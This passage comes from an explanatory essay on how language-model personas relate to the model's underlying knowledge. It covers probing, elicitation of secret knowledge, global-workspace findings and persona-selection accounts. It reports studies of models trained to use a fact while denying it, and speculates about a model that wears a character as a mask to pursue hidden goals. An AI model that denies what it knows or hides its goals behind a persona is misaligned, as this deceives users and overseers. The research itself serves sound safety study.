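Some of what distorts the model's answers also affects the record. Fine-tuning lowered the probes' partial-credit score from 0.78 to 0.68, so it either damaged the record or made it harder for the probes to read. In a separate test, the texts stated the genders of people in stereotypically male or female jobs. The model's answers favoured the stereotype, and so did the binding between job and gender, though significantly less. Some of the bias therefore enters while the model is reading the text.

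The "opposite" result suggests that telling a model how to speak can leave its record of the text nearly intact. If so, a model told to play Mira Sen, who couldn't hear where the glove was, would still have the glove's location in its activations, whatever it says as Mira.

### Facts a model uses but denies

Later, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word that appeared in neither its training data nor its prompt. The model used the word to choose its hints but never stated it. The researchers could recover the word from the model's activations, and also without looking inside the model.

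A follow-up paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), describes models trained to apply a fact while denying that they know it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The technique that worked best in every setting was to write the first few words of the reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret without involving activations. A denial may therefore depend on how the reply begins, so a persona's "I don't know" is poor evidence about what the model will do with a fact.

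*MechELK* (2026) combines several tools for reading activations with a causal check meant to exclude accidental correlations. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona, inside the same model, to report what the model knows. If the second persona's reports are accurate, one persona can state what another leaves out. But the training could also teach the second persona to make plausible guesses, so its reports need checking against facts that only the activations could have supplied.

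### Contents that many steps can use

A model may be able to use a fact in one kind of computation but not in others. For example, the slot for the previous character that Bogdan and Lindsey describe helped the model make comparisons but not answer direct questions.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, looks for contents that are available more widely. The researchers start from what a model could put into words if the occasion arose. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a small change in the residual stream at token $s$ would change the final layer, $L$, at that token or any later token $t$. They then average this effect over such pairs of tokens in a thousand prompts:

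$$J_\ell = \underset{s \le t}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \frac{\partial r_t^{(L)}}{\partial r_s^{(\ell)}}$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual step for scoring the next word gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, either next or later in the text. Averaging over many prompts separates the activation's general tendency to make the model mention something from its effect in one particular sentence.

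Only a few of the corresponding directions are strongly active at once. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. These contents therefore resemble the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, where many separate processes share a small amount of information. The comparison is about function, and the researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

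If this is right, a persona's reasoning depends mainly on a small part of what a probe can decode. But that part also includes information from outside the character's perspective. When a tuned Claude model plays a character other than Claude, its workspace represents the replies as "fictional", which the character would have no reason to think.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the "fictional" flag doesn't show that a hidden fact enters the workspace. Researchers could check whether one does in the scenes with Mira. If "church" ranked high in the middle layers while she said she had heard nothing, the model would have the glove's location available for her next decision, and a silent leak would be more likely than if only a specialised probe could find the word.

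### Who holds the knowledge

Three accounts of role-play differ on where this knowledge belongs. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a model predicting text sometimes infers the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who wrote it, and of other agents the text mentions. These inferred states then shape the continuation, much as a writer's own beliefs would.

Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe all of them, including any that conflict. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without labeling who wrote which. By the fifth token of an article, a linear probe could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. Setting the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles made it produce A-type statements 89% of the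 time.

This network contains both sets of statements, but Andreas doesn't think it believes either of them. When a training corpus comes from people who disagree, only the individual agents the model represents in a given text have beliefs. In one of Andreas's examples from GPT-3, Pat, who has never seen the demonstration, predicts that a bowling ball will land before a leaf in a vacuum chamber. The model then adds that the prediction is incorrect, so the same continuation contains both Pat's false belief and the correct physics.

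*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) distinguishes a simulator from its simulacra, the characters it produces. The simulator consists of the base model, the process that samples its words, and the user interface. Its capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its simulacra, but it has no agency of its own. On this account, the knowledge lies in the simulator and any goals belong to the character. A character's capacity therefore can't exceed the simulator's, but this limit doesn't determine how much of the simulator's knowledge the character will use.

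The third account, Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), compares the model to an author and the AI assistant to a character, called the Assistant. The model learns to simulate many characters in its first phase of training, and later training selects and refines this one. A character's error alone doesn't reveal what the author knows. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may be unable to write the character any better, or may have chosen the number for an unrelated purpose, such as a coded message.

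Leaks are the reverse case. When Mira names the church, on this account, the author most likely tried to write a character who lacked that knowledge and failed. This fits the finding that clearer wording in the prompt reduced the leaks.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an AI assistant does. At one end of the range of views they describe, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. At the other end, it is like an alien creature, which they call a shoggoth, that wears the character as a mask. In between, the model might have a simple mechanism for choosing among characters, or it might simulate an actor who plays the Assistant. That actor could be unfaithful to the role, like someone playing Hamlet who uses the lines to argue for higher pay. The character's ignorance would be least reassuring on the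 shoggoth view, because the model might use knowledge the character lacks to pursue goals that no character has.

None of these accounts gives each character a separate store of knowledge, so knowledge leaking between characters isn't evidence for one account over another. The quirky models are some evidence against Andreas's claim that beliefs exist only for agents in the text, because probes can still decode the right answer while the model answers as Bob. But the probes may be detecting what a well-informed writer would say, which is useful for predicting a lot of text. They can't show that the model itself believes the answer.

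One character's preferences can also affect what the model writes for another. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, in which heads meant a task the Assistant tends to choose and tails meant one it tends to avoid. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. Later training had therefore let the Assistant's preferences affect what the model wrote for the user.

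### Prompted and default values

If a persona shares the model's knowledge, it might also share the parts that produce the model's default behaviour. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* for ten basic human values, such as benevolence and power. They collected replies from models given no system prompt and from models told to hold a particular value. For each condition, they averaged the residual stream over replies that expressed the value and subtracted the average for replies that didn't.

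The resulting vectors, $v_{\text{int}}$ for default values and $v_{\text{prompt}}$ for prompted ones, pointed in partly similar directions at every layer. This isn't surprising, since both sets of replies express the same value and so probably use similar words. The parts they don't share are more informative. To isolate the part unique to the default, the researchers removed everything that lay along the prompted vector:

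$$v_{\text{int}}^{\perp} = v_{\text{int}} - \frac{v_{\text{int}} \cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}{v_{\text{prompt}} \cdot v_{\text{prompt}}}\, v_{\text{prompt}}$$

The part unique to default values made the wording of replies more varied, while the part unique to prompted values made the model follow instructions more closely. The effect on instruction-following held even in translation and in attempts to bypass the model's safety training, where the original value had little relevance.

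A prompted persona may therefore combine the model's ordinary dispositions with a general push to obey the prompt. This would help explain why instructions reduce leaks without removing the fact, but it is a conjecture. The study concerns values, and "you value novelty" describes a much simpler role than that of a person who has missed part of a conversation.

### What a role can limit

A character who is supposed to be ignorant of something may still act as if they knew it, as the leaks into searches and product ratings showed. The character's ignorance is part of the description the model has to follow, and the model may follow it in what the character says but not in what they choose.

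A persona also can't use everything the model knows. The quirky models gave Bob's wrong answers even though the right ones could be decoded from their activations. Still, a fact that goes unused in one prompt may be available in another. Supplying the first few words of a reply was enough to make models reveal secrets they had denied.

The leaks weaken the argument that role-play limits harm by restricting a model to what its character would know how to do. A model playing a medieval poisoner might still use modern chemistry in its advice, because the role doesn't reliably restrict it to medieval knowledge. Marks and colleagues likewise treat the model's actual capabilities, not the character's, as the limit on how well it can carry out the character's intentions.

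The role may still make harmful advice less likely, because instructions to be ignorant have some effect. But the experiments on leaks used gloves, dietary supplements and forecasting questions, so they can't show how often dangerous knowledge would leak. For a safety assessment, it makes sense to start from what the model can do and require separate evidence for any reduction in risk attributed to the role. Checking what the character says isn't enough, particularly if it can also run code or take other actions.

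Training a model to refuse can also limit what it writes, and this limit doesn't depend on a character's lack of knowledge. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or Assistant in the text, it always changed the subject.

A role can also cause harm by keeping knowledge out of an answer. A persona may confidently recommend the wrong dose of a medicine even though the right dose can be decoded from the model's activations. The quirky models are a mild example, since their errors came from the role and often not from a gap in the model's knowledge.

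### Speaking as the one who doesn't know

Much of the evidence about how models track beliefs comes from questions about other people. A model might represent Carla differently when it reads about her than when it speaks as her. If so, the lookbacks and routers found in models reading third-person stories might reveal little about personas.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) offers some support for this objection. In a text-based game, the model is a player in a room where people move objects between containers, leave and come back. The game then selects someone who will have to say what is in one of the containers, and a correct answer earns that person's team a point. The model can pass with no penalty, or take a half-point penalty to tell someone the contents or ask someone about them.

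When a teammate has to answer, the model should tell them the contents only if they missed a change. When the model has to answer, it should ask a teammate only if it may have missed something. A model that always made the same choice would be right half the time.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. The most recent models matched ten human players at judging what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at judging what it knew itself. The humans did about equally well on both. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks.

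These models probably succeeded with other players partly by tracking what those players knew. Adding more changes in what people knew made the models less accurate, while adding irrelevant events had no consistent effect.

The gap between self and others is harder to interpret, because the two tasks differ in more than whose knowledge matters. In the task about a teammate, the story describes the change that the teammate missed. In the task about the model's own player, the story ends with that player outside the room and others still inside, so the model has to consider that someone may have moved the object. It must also ask for information instead of giving it. A fairer comparison would put a third person in the player's position and have the model decide whether that person needs to ask. If models did well on that version, the problem would lie in representing themselves.

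Ackerman's task also differs from Mira's in that the prompt doesn't contain the fact the player lacks, whereas Mira's prompt does contain the fact she lacks. A model that fails to notice a gap in its own knowledge could be failing for a different reason than one that fails to withhold a fact it knows.

Evidence also suggests that models represent speakers and other characters in similar ways. Bogdan and Lindsey's two slots worked the same way when the assistant described itself. Marks and colleagues describe research that found a direction for the Assistant's identity already present in base models, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

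The quirky models allow a rough comparison between describing a character and speaking as one. With the hemisphere prompts, the model says what Bob thinks, while the addition prompts end with "Bob:", so it answers as him. On hard questions, the best probe recovered 92% of the gap for the hemispheres and 81% for addition. The two sets cover different subjects, so the difference means little, but the right answer was decodable in both. But those answers are facts about the world, and a model speaking as Mira also needs to represent what she missed.
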